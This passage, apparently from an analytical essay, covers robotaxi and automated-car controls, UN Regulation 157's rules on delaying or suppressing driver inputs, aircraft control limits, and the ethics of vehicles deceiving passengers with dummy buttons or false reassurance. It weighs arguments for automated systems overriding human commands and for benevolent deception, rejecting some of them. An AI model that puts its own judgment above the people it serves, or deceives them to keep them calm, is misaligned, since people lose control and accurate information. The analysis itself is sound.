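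TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026) notes that a person sometimes has to move even a robotaxi around a depot or out of a tight spot, and the joystick may be only for that. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, had said earlier that the car could have a wheel and pedals "if we have to".

Tesla's plan for first responders, quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don’t Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, lets emergency crews use the on-board controls once Tesla has checked their identity. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) says that moving the car requires low-voltage power, and that the touchscreen does not respond without it. If crews cannot use the controls, they may have to push the car and turn the front wheels by hand, Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* reports. These procedures do little to satisfy the firefighters who want a steering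 wheel.

Tesla has also built some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals for testing, and UA.News reports that these usually run as level 2 cars. The company therefore provides driving controls where it relies on a person to supervise and omits them otherwise. This fits the principle that anyone with a duty to drive needs the means to do it. The joystick fits less well, since a passenger who sees one on the screen may reasonably expect it to work. One of the two riders tried to drive even though he suspected that he was not supposed to see the joystick.

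### After someone presses stop

Passengers without a wheel can still request a stop, so the case for removing the driving controls depends a good deal on how the car responds. The rider guide that Tesla published on 4 September describes several ways to end a trip.

| What the rider does | What the Cybercab does | When Tesla recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Touches "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can | When there is no immediate danger |
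| Presses the STOP button between the ceiling lights | The same, and connects the rider to support | In emergencies only |
| Lifts the door lever all the way | Opens the door and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, but may pull over instead at high speed | In imminent danger, or if the car has not stopped after a request |
| Lifts the door lever slightly | Carries on driving | Not as a way to stop |

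Pressing the STOP button therefore requests the same manoeuvre as pressing the "Pull Over" icon, although the guide reserves one for emergencies. The quickest way to stop the car is the door lever, which most people would expect only to open the door. Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident, and that pulling the lever all the way may damage the window or trim. According to the guide for emergency crews, unbuckling a seat belt should also make the car disengage and park, although the rider guide says only that the car "might" pull over or cancel the ride if someone misuses a belt.

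The guide gives no times or distances for pulling over. At 100 km/h, a car that spends 30 seconds looking for a safe place covers more than 800 metres. A delay like that is fine for a passenger who feels sick, but it makes pulling over useless to one who can see a stopped lorry ahead. The lever is useless in that situation too if the software responds to it by pulling over.

All of these methods except opening the door mechanically also depend on the car's computers. They can help when the software drives badly but still processes requests properly. If the software's estimate of the car's position or surroundings is wrong, it will use that same estimate to choose a place to stop.

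Waymo and Zoox likewise let riders ask the car to stop, and leave the manoeuvre to the software. However, asking a person for help does not always stop the car. In January 2025, CBS News and other outlets reported that a Waymo carrying Mike Johns had repeatedly circled a car park in Arizona while he was trying to get to the airport. He rang support from inside the car, but the employee told him she could not control it, and it took several minutes to get the car out of its loop. Waymo said it had since fixed the fault with a software update.

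Nobody was hurt, and at car-park speed Johns was probably in little danger. The episode matters because he reached a person who could not do what he wanted. Waymo's remote staff advise the system but do not drive the car. That may be sensible, but a passenger who calls for help is unlikely to know the difference between remote assistance and remote driving.

Railways have long faced a similar problem. Pulling the emergency alarm does not always stop a train immediately, though many passengers assume it does. On the London Underground, a driver who gets an alarm between stations will normally carry on to the next platform, where staff or an ambulance can reach the carriage. A tunnel is one of the worst places to stop if there is smoke in a carriage. Under the European Union's technical rules for trains, the alarm applies the brakes while a train is leaving a platform. Once the train has left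 the platform, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the brakes come on, and can then choose where to stop.

So a stop control that delays is not a false control, and it may save the person who used it. But a train has a driver, who decides where to stop with some idea of what kind of emergency it might be. The European rules also require the driver's acknowledgement to be perceptible at the alarm handle, so the passenger can tell that the alarm worked even while the train keeps moving. The robotaxi has neither a driver nor this acknowledgement, so a rider who presses STOP and feels no braking has to guess whether the button is broken, the car is looking for a lay-by, or the system has not registered the press.

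A company could cheaply measure whether riders know what the button does, by asking them at the end of a first trip what the car would be doing ten seconds after they pressed it. For anyone who answers "stopped", a screen showing the chosen stopping place and the seconds remaining would correct the mistake without making the car stop any sooner.

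## The case for letting the car delay or filter human commands

A car can keep its wheel and pedals without responding to every movement of them. It might finish an emergency stop before it hands over the driving, or ignore a turn of the wheel that would steer it into a bus. People who favour this kind of conditional override can agree that an occupant should usually be able to take over, but they think the middle of an emergency is often a bad time to do it.

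Under SAE International's taxonomy, a level 4 system, unlike a level 3 system, may delay when its user asks to drive. It normally disengages only after a human has started driving or the car has reached a minimal risk condition. Pressing "manual" in a level 4 car therefore begins a handover that the person still has to complete. The taxonomy describes how such systems behave and offers no evidence that delay is safer, but simple arithmetic shows why it might be.

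### Handing over in the middle of a stop

The lorry is again 80 metres ahead of a car doing 100 km/h. Suppose the system has detected it and starts braking at 8 m/s², close to the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. The car stops after three and a half seconds and about 48 metres, with 32 metres to spare.

Suppose the person in the driver's seat looks up and presses "manual" just as the braking starts, and the car immediately releases the brakes. If the person needs 2.5 seconds to drop the phone, find the pedal and press it hard, the car covers about 69 metres in that time. That leaves only 11 metres for braking, and the car hits the lorry at about 88 km/h. If the person presses the button a second later, when the car has already slowed to 71 km/h, the impact is at about 60 km/h. Both outcomes are worse than if the person had not pressed the button.

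The result depends heavily on the assumed 2.5 seconds. A driver whose foot is already over the brake might lose only a few metres, and anyone who reaches full braking within about 1.1 seconds still stops in time.

The case for delay also depends on what "obey at once" means. The car could give up the steering immediately but keep braking until the driver presses a pedal. Many new cars also have separate automatic emergency braking, which could brake again after the driving system switches off. A designer should probably consider these less intrusive ways to avoid the 88 km/h collision before delaying the handover.

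### The conditions in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the most detailed public rules on the question. It covers systems that drive a car by themselves on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. The version described here took effect in January 2023, and the UN has since added supplements. The regulation uses "override" more narrowly than most people do. A driver overrides the system when their input takes priority over its steering or speed control while the system stays active. "Deactivation" means the system is off.

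| What the driver does | What normally happens |
|---|---|
| Uses the off switch while steering | The system switches off |
| Turns the wheel with enough force for long enough | The driver's steering takes priority and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel | The driver's braking takes priority and the system switches off |
| Brakes harder than the system with no hands on the wheel | The driver's braking takes priority, the system keeps steering, and a takeover request begins |
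| Presses the accelerator | The car may speed up, and a takeover request begins |
| Takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request, while paying attention | The system switches off |

Several of these conditions protect against accidents with the controls. The off switch must require an action such as a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs, so that an accidental bump cannot turn the system off. The car must also make sure that the driver is steering when they use the switch, for instance by having it on the wheel.

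The steering threshold depends partly on whether the driver is paying attention. The driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or when head movements point mainly towards the driving task. The manufacturer chooses the exact force and duration, and has to justify any variation to the approval testers. This partly solves the problem of the owner who has just woken up, because the car can require a firmer pull from someone whose eyes are closed. But a driver who looked up from a phone half a second ago can also count as attentive, and may not know what is in the next lane.

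The regulation also lets the car delay switching itself off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of an imminent collision has gone. A risk counts as imminent once braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the crash. At 100 km/h, that point is about 77 metres from a stationary obstacle, so a car 80 metres from the lorry reaches that point a tenth of a second later.

The car is also allowed to weaken or suppress the effect of any control if the system has detected that the driver's input is itself creating an imminent risk of collision. Examples are swerving into an occupied lane and accelerating with the lorry ahead. Hard braking for the lorry would not normally qualify, because the braking doesn't create the danger.

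A driver who sees the lorry and brakes harder than the system therefore gets the extra braking, but one who tries to switch the system off may have to wait. This seems sensible, because extra braking can help even if the driver has only half understood the scene, while switching the system off helps only if the driver is ready to do everything it was doing.

The permissions are much broader when the system or the car has a severe failure. The manufacturer may then use "different strategies" for override and deactivation, provided it declares them and the testers assess whether control passes safely to the driver. Some latitude is hard to avoid, since a burst tyre and a failed control unit call for different responses. But supporters of an unconditional override want one most during a severe failure, and the text does not guarantee one then.

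The regulation requires the car to record each time it weakens or suppresses a driver's input. A permitted delay may frustrate the driver, but the mode indicator must show the system as active until it is off.

### "At any time"

According to the introduction to United Nations Regulation 157, the driver can override the system "at any time". That is hard to reconcile with a later paragraph that allows the car to suppress the driver's steering. The numbered requirements matter more in practice, because a car that meets them is approved, but the introduction is the part that journalists and car buyers are most likely to read.

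In May 2026 the UK proposed a wider set of changes that included replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the proposal without giving a reason for the new word. One plausible reason is that "override" has the narrow technical meaning described above, so telling drivers they can override the system doesn't make clear that they can switch it off.

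Changing only that word, though, would not make the sentence accurate. The car may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre, so it would also be wrong to say that the driver can deactivate the system at any time. It would be clearer to say that the driver can normally take over at once and then list the exceptions.

A similar mismatch exists between the SAE taxonomy and Regulation 157, under which Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system had its European approval. In the taxonomy, a level 3 system disengages at once, but the regulation allows a delay in an emergency. A driver who had learned only the SAE definition would expect the system to disengage immediately in an emergency, when it might not.

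### When the car has misread the road

Now suppose there is no lorry. The system has mistaken a bridge's shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s² on an open motorway. A van is following 40 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s².

The person in the front car has been watching the road, knows that nothing is there, and presses the accelerator after one second of braking. By then the car has slowed to 71 km/h. If it obeys, it can hold that speed or accelerate, the van closes by about 13 metres, and nobody is hurt. If the car brakes for two more seconds, its speed falls to 14 km/h. The van would need about 48 metres to match that speed safely, but it has only 40.

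Regulation 157 gives little help to this driver, whose car brakes too much. It helps more when the car brakes too little, because it requires the driver's harder braking to take priority. But it says only that the accelerator "may" do so, and the off switch may have to wait until the imaginary danger has passed.

The false alarm clearly shows the circularity described earlier, because a faulty system decides whether someone can correct it. The objection is weaker when the system has missed a real lorry, because it has not started an emergency manoeuvre and so is not allowed to delay commands. The filter could then do harm only if the system made a second mistake, such as wrongly detecting a car in the empty lane the driver wants to swerve into, and even then the brake should work.

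How often the car should obey a human command depends on how reliably the command indicates that the car has made a mistake. In an invented example, cars make 1,000 emergency manoeuvres, 900 in response to real dangers and 100 in response to false alarms. Watchful drivers try to cancel 45 of the justified manoeuvres and 60 of the false alarms, so they are right in 60 cases out of 105. Drivers who wake with a start try to cancel three in ten manoeuvres whether or not the danger is real. That makes 270 justified manoeuvres and 30 false alarms, so they are right in only 30 cases out of 300. If wrongly obeying a command does as much harm as wrongly delaying one, the same car with the same software should obey the watchful drivers and delay the startled drivers' commands.

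That is a good argument for taking attention into account, as Regulation 157 does for steering. But a car would need a better test than where someone is looking. How long the person has been watching would probably be more informative, and a camera that already tracks the driver's gaze could record it.

A time limit would also reduce the harm from a false alarm. The paragraph that permits delay during an emergency manoeuvre sets no maximum in seconds. Braking from 130 km/h to a standstill at 8 m/s² takes about four and a half seconds, so a five-second limit would allow a full stop on a dry road while preventing a system responding to a false alarm from delaying the driver's command much longer. A wet road would require a longer limit. A five-second limit would not have saved the driver in front of the van, who needed the car to respond within a second or two.

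### The rules adopted in June 2026

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted broader rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules are in two texts because they fall under two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which authorities approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals, and the global technical regulation to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

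By the autumn, neither text had changed what a car must do. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the other text, but can decline in writing if it decides it cannot adopt it.

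NHTSA lists the safety of interactions between the user and the system among the subjects the new rules cover, but does not describe when a car must hand over control. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a Chinese proposal from June 2025 to amend a draft provision on "suppression of controls", so the drafters were then considering some kind of filter on human input. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment of May 2026 on whether a person's gaze is on the area relevant to driving, which suggests that the new rules, like Regulation 157, include a check on attention.

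The UK also proposed guidance for when a police officer or another "road safety agent" gives instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car with a fallback user, someone who must be ready to drive, could hand control to that person. Manufacturers could also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive. Letting the officer drive is close to what the Austin firefighters wanted, and it shows that a car can block a passenger's commands while still letting someone else take control.

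Passenger stop requests are harder to trace, and these summaries do not describe what a car must do when a rider asks it to stop. For robotaxis, this question matters more than steering thresholds, since a stop request may be the rider's only control.

Much may depend on each manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the forum the drafts rely more on a safety case, a company's documented argument that its system is safe, than on strict tests with pass marks. Two companies could therefore make different arguments for different delays. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a possible vote on the accompanying guidance in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a December 2026 working-group meeting still includes user safety and mentions a 2026 version of SAE's taxonomy,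 so the wording about delay at level 4 may change as well.

### What a stamp on the accelerator means

Rules for ordinary emergency braking presume the opposite and let the driver override the system. UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking. Any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency can do this, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Because a human is driving throughout and the automatic braking lasts only a moment, it is reasonable to assume that a driver who gives a firm input understands the situation.

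Pedal-error systems treat a hard press of the accelerator near an obstacle as a probable mistake. The European Commission's *KOM (2024) 0486* (2024) lists a new UN regulation on acceleration control for pedal error, which has since become Regulation 175. It covers drivers who mean to brake but press the accelerator instead, typically while parking. In the approval test, the car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the accelerator is pressed to the floor. The system must prevent the collision or make it much gentler.

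A driver who floors the accelerator may be correcting the car's mistake or making one. The situation helps to distinguish the two. Few drivers stopped a metre from a wall want full acceleration, while a driver at 100 km/h may have a good reason to cancel the car's braking.

The consequences of a wrong guess also differ. Blocking the accelerator by mistake in a car park usually wastes a few seconds, but occasionally it is more serious, such as when a car is trapped on a railway crossing with the barrier down in front of it. The driver needs to push through the barrier, but the sensors may register only an obstacle. A system that gives way when the driver keeps pressing the pedal, or releases it and presses again, would handle this better than one that blocks the accelerator indefinitely. However, a confused driver may also keep pressing, and the system would then let the car accelerate.

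### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airliners have filtered pilots' commands for decades, though Airbus and Boeing do it differently. In an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the pilot moves a sidestick and computers work out how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers limit bank to 67 degrees and, with the flaps in, limit the load to 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also keep the aircraft from stalling, however hard the pilot pulls. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Its control wheel pushes back once the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

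A hard limit lets a pilot react to rising ground by pulling the stick all the way back, without having to judge how much load the wings can take. A soft limit lets the pilot exceed it in an emergency the designers did not anticipate. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled about 5 g while recovering from the dive, which bent the aircraft, but they landed it. An Airbus-style hard limit would have prevented that pull, though it might also have prevented the roll that led to the dive.

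Hard limits can also act on bad data. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia sent the flight computers false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The computers twice pushed the nose down in level flight. The captain later reported that pulling back on the stick seemed to have no effect at first. The accident injured at least 119 people.

Airbus designs reduce this risk by dropping some protections when the computers detect that their data are unreliable. But the crew then has to fly without those protections when something else has already gone wrong. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost its autopilot and stall protection. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The loss of stall protection was only one factor in the accident, but it shows that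 withdrawing a filter has its own dangers, especially for people who have come to rely on it.

The comparison with aircraft supports filters in cars only up to a point. An aircraft's limits depend mainly on its own speed, angle and load, which several sensors measure. Whether a swerve will hit something depends on where other road users are and what they will do next, which is much harder to establish. The closest equivalent in a car is probably anti-lock braking. When a wheel is about to lock, it releases some of the brake pressure the driver has applied, and hardly anyone asks for a way to overrule it. The case for a filter is strong when the filter works from measurements like wheel speed, and gets weaker the more the filter depends on recognising what is on the road.

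Pilots also train for losing these protections. A car owner may first feel the steering resist in an emergency. A short, low-speed demonstration on a closed course would be cheap compared with a flight simulator and would teach owners more than a paragraph in the manual.

### Guardian angels and shared control

Some designers would also use the car's judgement to correct human drivers. In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Steffen Maurer and colleagues explored letting an automated vehicle override its driver. Such a car could let a human drive and step in when that person was about to cause a crash. In 2019, Gill Pratt of the Toyota Research Institute described a system called Guardian in similar terms. He compared it to a fighter jet, in which computers translate what the pilot wants into movements within safe limits.

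Unlike a takeover request, a guardian doesn't rely on a distracted driver to take over, but its justified interventions will sometimes look like faults. If the car doesn't pull out when told to and a motorcycle then passes, the driver can see why, but if the motorcycle slows down or turns off, the driver sees only that the car ignored a command. A brief display of what the system had detected would help drivers judge the intervention. Whether people would accept such a car is also a separate question from whether it intervenes at the right times. Drivers might like a guardian that is often wrong but rarely noticeable, or reject one that saves lives but annoys them every week.

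A guardian could take full control or only push on the wheel. Researchers distinguish between *traded* control, in which the human and the machine take turns doing a task, and *shared* control, in which both do it at the same time. A takeover request leads to a trade. With shared control, the steering wheel might pull gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers. In 2003, Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA compared shared control to riding a horse. The rider can hold the reins loosely or tightly, and the horse will still avoid a tree without instructions.

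Joost de Winter, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and David Abbink set out the dispute in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2023), which grew out of about ten years of debates they held in front of students. Abbink argued that shared control through forces on the steering wheel could remedy several known problems with automation, including loss of awareness and fading skill. A driver whose hands are on the wheel can feel what the system is about to do and push back before it has done much. De Winter argued that traded control offers more for road safety. One argument for it is that a driver who must keep steering gets little of the benefit of automation and can still introduce human error where the machine could manage alone.

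They did agree that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. A quiet motorway therefore suits a system that drives alone and hands over at the end. The lorry case is awkward because it starts on a quiet motorway and becomes complicated within a second, too quickly for anyone to switch from traded to shared control.

Under Regulation 157, the car and driver mostly trade control, but a driver who brakes without touching the wheel shares the task for a while, because the system keeps steering. After the system switches off, the car may also keep helping with the steering and gradually reduce that help while the driver gets used to the task. A gradual handover like this seems better than a sudden one, provided there is time for it.

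When a driver and an automated car share the steering, the designer has to decide what happens if they steer in opposite directions. If a shaft connects the steering wheel to the tyres, the car can suppress a swerve only by pushing against the driver's hands, and drivers in some experiments have pushed back. This is unpleasant, but the driver can feel the car resisting, and a strong driver has some chance of overpowering it. Steer-by-wire replaces the shaft with an electronic connection, so the designer also chooses what the driver feels, and could let the steering wheel turn freely while the car ignores it.

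## The case for and against deceiving passengers to keep them calm

If a car ignored the steering wheel and the driver did not notice, the driver would still believe they were steering. Most engineers would treat this as a fault. Some designers and philosophers have asked whether such deception could be kind, because a frightened person who feels in control may stay calmer and be less likely to open a door at speed. Even if false controls and messages do calm people, that does not settle whether using them is permissible.

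### Lies, silence and reassurance

The moral philosopher Sissela Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive someone (*Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*). Deception is broader because it doesn't require a statement. A doctor with bad news can mislead a patient just by looking cheerful, and a dummy stop button can mislead a rider in the same way.

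Many definitions of deception include any intentional causing of a false belief. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, prefers to limit it to intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood, because people can also manipulate others into false beliefs without convincing them of anything. A car that plays slow music while its brakes are failing may leave its passengers thinking that all is well, although nobody has told them so. For Cohen this would probably be manipulation and not deception. The passengers are equally mistaken either way, so the label matters less than the consequences of their mistake.

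Silence is often harmless. *The Costs of Deception* (2002), a paper on whether researchers may mislead the people in their experiments, quotes an economist who sees "a world of difference" between not telling people things and telling them wrong things. It then asks what happens when silence leads people to fall back on default assumptions. Riders assume that a red button marked STOP will stop the vehicle, so a company that installs a fake one without telling them is relying on a false belief.

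Simplification leaves out detail that the listener does not need. "Stopping for an obstacle" is a fair summary of the sensor readings, but it becomes deceptive if the missing detail would have changed what the passenger did. Honest reassurance is a true statement chosen to comfort, such as "the car has detected the deer and is braking". If the car will probably hit the deer, according to the system's data, then "you are safe" is false reassurance.

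### Benevolent deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) make the best-known defence of deceptive design in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*. They define benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". They complain that the stigma around deception has led researchers to concentrate on eradicating malicious deception and ignore the useful kind. They argue that designers deceive people anyway and may as well have principles for doing it.

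Eytan Adar, a computer scientist, has collected hundreds of examples of technology that deceives its users, and Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes several. In the 1960s, electronic telephone exchanges sometimes misdialled, and the engineers let the calls go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had misdialled and tried again. When Netflix's servers fail, the service replaces personal recommendations with a list of popular films. Some experimental rehabilitation robots under-report the force a patient is exerting, so that the patient pushes past a learned sense of weakness and recovers sooner.

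On Adar's account, these deceptions are benevolent because they benefit the user, whereas malevolent deception benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. The rehabilitation robot meets this condition well, because the patient came to recover. There is also some experimental support for deceiving people for their own good. Shim and Arkin (2016) found that a robot's deception helped elderly people during a task that combined movement and thinking.

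The telephone exchange is a more awkward case because callers, though they lost only a few seconds, took the blame for the company's error, and the company kept its reputation for reliability. The University of Waterloo's *Is honesty always the best policy in design?* finds a similar mixture in tax software that shows a needless progress bar. Users distrusted an instant answer, so the delay reassured them that the program had checked every deduction. It also made the work look harder, which helps the provider justify its fee. Adar and colleagues' definition allows both parties to gain, so it includes deceptions that mainly serve the company, as long as the user gets something.

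*Responsibility and the illusion of control*, a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, suggests that a car might silently soften the braking when its owner brakes too hard. Owners who think they are still in control may feel safer, take more responsibility for what the car does, and accept a technology that saves lives but sometimes fails. Keen drivers would also keep the experience of driving. The post presents these arguments as a provocation and raises the concern of who would own up after a crash. The argument about responsibility seems the weakest, since it relies on owners feeling answerable for braking they do not control.

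Safety is a better reason to deceive passengers than comfort is. Suppose a car with a faulty motor is slowing down, and an accurate warning would make one passenger in a hundred open a door before the car stops. If nobody can do anything useful with the warning, a vaguer or even a false message might prevent injuries. Most people who accept that lying to save a life can be right should take this argument seriously.

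### Do robots need to be able to deceive?

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell made a more general case for robots that can deceive in a 2017 book chapter, *White Lies and Silver Tongues*. They told Gizmodo that much friendly conversation is technically deceptive. People praise haircuts they don't like and feign interest in a colleague's team, which helps them get along. Robots that work closely with people, for instance as nurses or guides, will need some of the same tact. They may also need to lie for more serious reasons. If a murderer asks a robot where his victim is, the robot can only stay silent unless it is able to lie and send him the wrong way.

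To deceive well, a robot needs some representation of what other people believe and want. It also needs "standing norms", such as being truthful or polite, and the ability to represent ulterior motives that may override them. The philosopher John Danaher explains in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) that Isaac and Bridewell count an utterance as deceptive when it breaks the norms of the conversation to serve an ulterior end, so even a true remark can deceive. If a passenger asked whether the brakes were working and the car announced the arrival time, this would be paltering, Isaac and Bridewell's term for distracting someone with an irrelevant truth.

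The murderer example doesn't justify deceiving a passenger, because the robot in it deceives an outsider who has no claim to the truth. The equivalent in a robotaxi would be falsely telling a man who is trying to force the door that the police are one minute away. Bridewell also points out that nobody has to believe what a robot says, since people judge information by its source and context. That argument is reasonable for someone buying a used car, but weaker for a passenger travelling at 100 km/h, who has perhaps two seconds to judge a statement and no other source to check it against.

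### "Everything is in control"

Yekta and Schöning (2024) come close to recommending false reassurance in cars, though they don't discuss it as such. In *HMI for Autonomous Vehicles*, they review research on human-machine interfaces (the displays, sounds and other signals through which a car and its occupants communicate) and sketch a design for driverless cars meant to tell passengers, "even in emergency situations, that everything is in control".

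In one design, when a deer, for example, appears in front of the car, coloured light in the cabin shows passengers that the car has recognised the situation, and the seats vibrate to prepare them for a swerve. The design also tries to reduce fear itself. A smartwatch measures each passenger's stress, and directional loudspeakers play calming music that only that passenger hears. The car then adds gentle vibrations from the seat or from electronic textiles. If these do not work, it adds ambient light.

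Yekta and Schöning did not test the design on passengers. Most of the information it gives is accurate, since the light is correct if the car has detected the deer and the vibration warns of a real manoeuvre. But the general message would be false if the car had detected the deer too late to avoid it, and they do not require the system's own data to support the message before passengers receive it. They recommend calming people in emergencies, which is a weaker claim than recommending that a car deceive them, but a manufacturer could easily build a system that deceives passengers while believing that it only calms them.

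Their review also cites evidence for being more truthful with passengers. Being well informed may reduce passengers' discomfort by strengthening their sense of control, and in one cited study, more visual information led to more trust.

### Buttons that are said to do nothing

Defenders of deceptive design often cite everyday controls that supposedly do nothing. Pacific Standard says dummy crossing and lift buttons serve only to give impatient people a false sense of agency. The evidence that such buttons do nothing is mixed. The Prindle Institute's *The White Lies of Everyday Placebos* (2016) repeats the usual figures from *The New York Times*, but doc.surf's *Placebo button*, a copy of a wiki article, lists some exceptions.

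| Control | What is documented | What is lore |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing buttons | New York City deactivated more than 2,500 and left up signs telling people to press them | That crossing buttons in general do nothing. Some work only at night, and at some crossings the green signal appears only after a press |
| Office thermostats | In one survey, 51 of 70 respondents said they had installed dummies | That most office thermostats are dummies |
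| Lift "door close" buttons | US disability law makes lift doors stay open long enough for people with wheelchairs or crutches, so riders cannot hurry them during that time | That the button never works for anyone, anywhere |

The thermostat survey is real but weak evidence. It apparently comes from an informal poll by an American trade magazine in 2003, and the respondents were not a random sample. The Prindle Institute also repeats a claim that dummy thermostats cut service calls by over 75 per cent, but this is better treated as an anecdote than as a measured average. The lift button works for everybody in many countries.

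New York installed its crossing buttons as working controls and left them in place after computers took over the timing of the lights. Only the dummy thermostats were clearly installed to pacify people, and they also spared building staff complaints. The stakes are higher in a robotaxi, where a rider may press STOP because the cabin is filling with smoke, than at a crossing, where a pedestrian who presses a dead button waits for a light that was going to change anyway.

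### What is wrong with a kind lie

Deceiving people for their own good is a form of paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their benefit. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives the example of police who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, when they know he died slowly and painfully. The lie spares her anguish, but the police have also decided for her how much she will know about his death.

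Deception also harms passengers by giving them false beliefs about the car that affect what they do next. Someone who thinks the stop button works may not learn how to use the door lever. Someone told that everything is fine may unbuckle a child to comfort her. In effect, the designer has chosen for them, using facts about the car that they did not have. This objection is weaker when passengers have no choice left to make, so defenders of deception tend to cite cases that last only a few seconds.

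Bok's *test of publicity* is whether a lie would survive open discussion. Stein's *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* turns Bok's approach into a procedure for counsellors. They should first look for a truthful alternative and lie only as a last resort, then weigh the moral arguments on both sides, and finally ask how the public would react to learning of the lie and its circumstances. A company could apply the same test by drafting a press release, and would find it hard to publish one saying that its emergency button is not connected to anything but comforts passengers.

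Policies that rely on concealment can fairly be held to a test of publicity, because some of them pass it. Most people accept unmarked police cars because a town can announce that it uses them, and defend the policy in public, without revealing which cars they are. A dummy stop button fails the test because announcing it would tell every rider that the button is useless.

In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) argues that the usual arguments that a moral theory must be suitable to teach publicly fail. A theory could be correct even if teaching it to everyone would do harm. But this argument is about moral theories, and a company that asks strangers to trust it with their lives has further reasons to be able to defend its policies to them.

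### Lies about the road and lies about the car

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. In *external state deception*, the robot gives a false signal about the world outside it, as when a voice says the road is clear and it isn't. In *superficial state deception*, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, as when a car has a dummy stop button but can't stop on request. In *hidden state deception*, the robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has, as when a car secretly softens the driver's braking.

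Danaher holds that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He is thinking mainly of robots that seem affectionate, and argues that consistent behaviour is the best evidence anyone ever has of another being's feelings. But he also requires the signal to fit the rest of the robot's behaviour, and says that painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. His argument therefore does not excuse a STOP button that never stops the car when someone presses it.

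Danaher judges hidden state deception more harshly, and calls it betrayal, when it undermines a "thick" relation, one based on shared history and loyalty, such as friendship. But he gives the autonomous vehicle as an example of a robot that may stay in a "thin" relation, more like a contract, so his argument from betrayal offers passengers little extra protection. He also mentions professional relationships that involve duties of loyalty, such as that between lawyer and client. A company that transports people who have no way of driving the car themselves seems a reasonable candidate for similar duties.

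*Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports a survey of reactions to deceptive robots in three scenarios. In one, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would soon be home. Respondents found it acceptable for a robot to lie about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not to lie about its own capabilities. They usually blamed the deception on third parties such as the developers. Although a survey can't settle what is right, these results suggest that the public would object more to a dummy button than to a false but soothing remark about the road.

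Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that deception does not require intent. They focus on the person who ends up with the false belief, and hold that deception by robots is wrong when it leads to harm, for instance because people trust a machine to do something it cannot. If a manufacturer disconnects a button during a redesign and forgets to remove it, a passenger who presses it because there is smoke in the cabin is no better off than one who presses a deliberate dummy.

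This is a good answer to a company that says it meant well. But on its own it would count every misunderstanding as a deception, even when the rider ignored clear instructions. A fairer standard would hold the company responsible only for riders' false beliefs that it could have foreseen and easily corrected.

### A stop button connected to nothing

The argument for a dummy stop button is that seeing it relaxes nervous riders, few ever press it, and a needless stop on a motorway is dangerous. The first two points apply equally to a working button. In a hypothetical fleet carrying a million riders, seeing a stop button might calm 100,000 of them, and 50 might press it because something is badly wrong. A dummy would calm the 100,000 as well as a working button would, but it would not help the 50.

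A dummy control's only advantage is that it prevents needless stops. A button that makes the car pull over when it safely can, as the Cybercab's is supposed to, already removes most of the danger of such stops. The dummy therefore fails the first step of Bok's procedure, because a truthful alternative does nearly everything it does. It also harms the 50 in a second way, by taking up time they could spend calling for help or trying the door.

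### A wheel that turns for the last two seconds

Deception is easiest to defend when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose one is two seconds away. The car disconnects the steering wheel but lets it turn, so that the person in the driver's seat spends those seconds trying to steer rather than in helpless terror. If they die, they never learn that the wheel was disconnected, and they have lost no choice that could have saved them.

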